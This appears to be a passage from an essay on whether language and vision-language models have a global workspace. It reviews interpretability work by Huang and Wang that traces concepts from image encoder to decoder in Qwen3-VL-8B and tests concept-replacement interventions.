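Butlin and colleagues point out that broadcast to all modules is hard to define in a system without clear modules. A brain process that never receives the broadcast directly still belongs to a module that does. A language model may instead consist of many circuits of different sizes, some of which J-space never affects. The contents of J-space could influence the rest of the model widely without serving the purpose of a workspace, which is to coordinate separate specialists.

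Vision-language models have a clearer division of labour. An encoder network processes the image, and a connector passes the result to the decoder, a language model that also reads the question. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) built a version of the J-lens that gives results for both networks in the same vocabulary, so they could follow a concept from the image to the answer.

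They first tested whether a concept becomes readable just before the answer, whatever its source. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B 100 questions with a picture as evidence, a sentence naming the answer, both or neither. Pictures and sentences each made the answer more readable in the decoder, though sentences did so more reliably. In a question about a skateboarding trick, "grind" ranked ninth among all tokens when the model had no evidence and first when it had either a picture or a sentence.

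The concepts that the decoder made readable also depended on the question, for instance on whether it asked about an object or its colour. These concepts affected later reasoning. If the model is shown a Canadian flag, one can replace its representation of Canada with that of Australia and see whether its answer for the capital changes from Ottawa to Canberra. Such interventions could redirect answers that took several steps to reach.

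Replacing a larger set of directions generally had a stronger effect than replacing the single direction for the concept's name. For the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked 116th in the lens's list but was among the five most important words for reconstructing what the model represented. This supports Butlin and colleagues' suspicion that single tokens capture only part of a concept.

Huang and Wang also followed a model through training. Concepts from images became readable in the decoder early on, before the model had learned to reliably select the one the question called for. Models from different families ended up with similar abilities but different internal organisation.

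These models come closer to having specialised processors that share a common format, but information passes only from the encoder to the decoder. The decoder can select the colour of a bicycle and use it to answer a question, but the encoder processes the image the same way whatever the question is.
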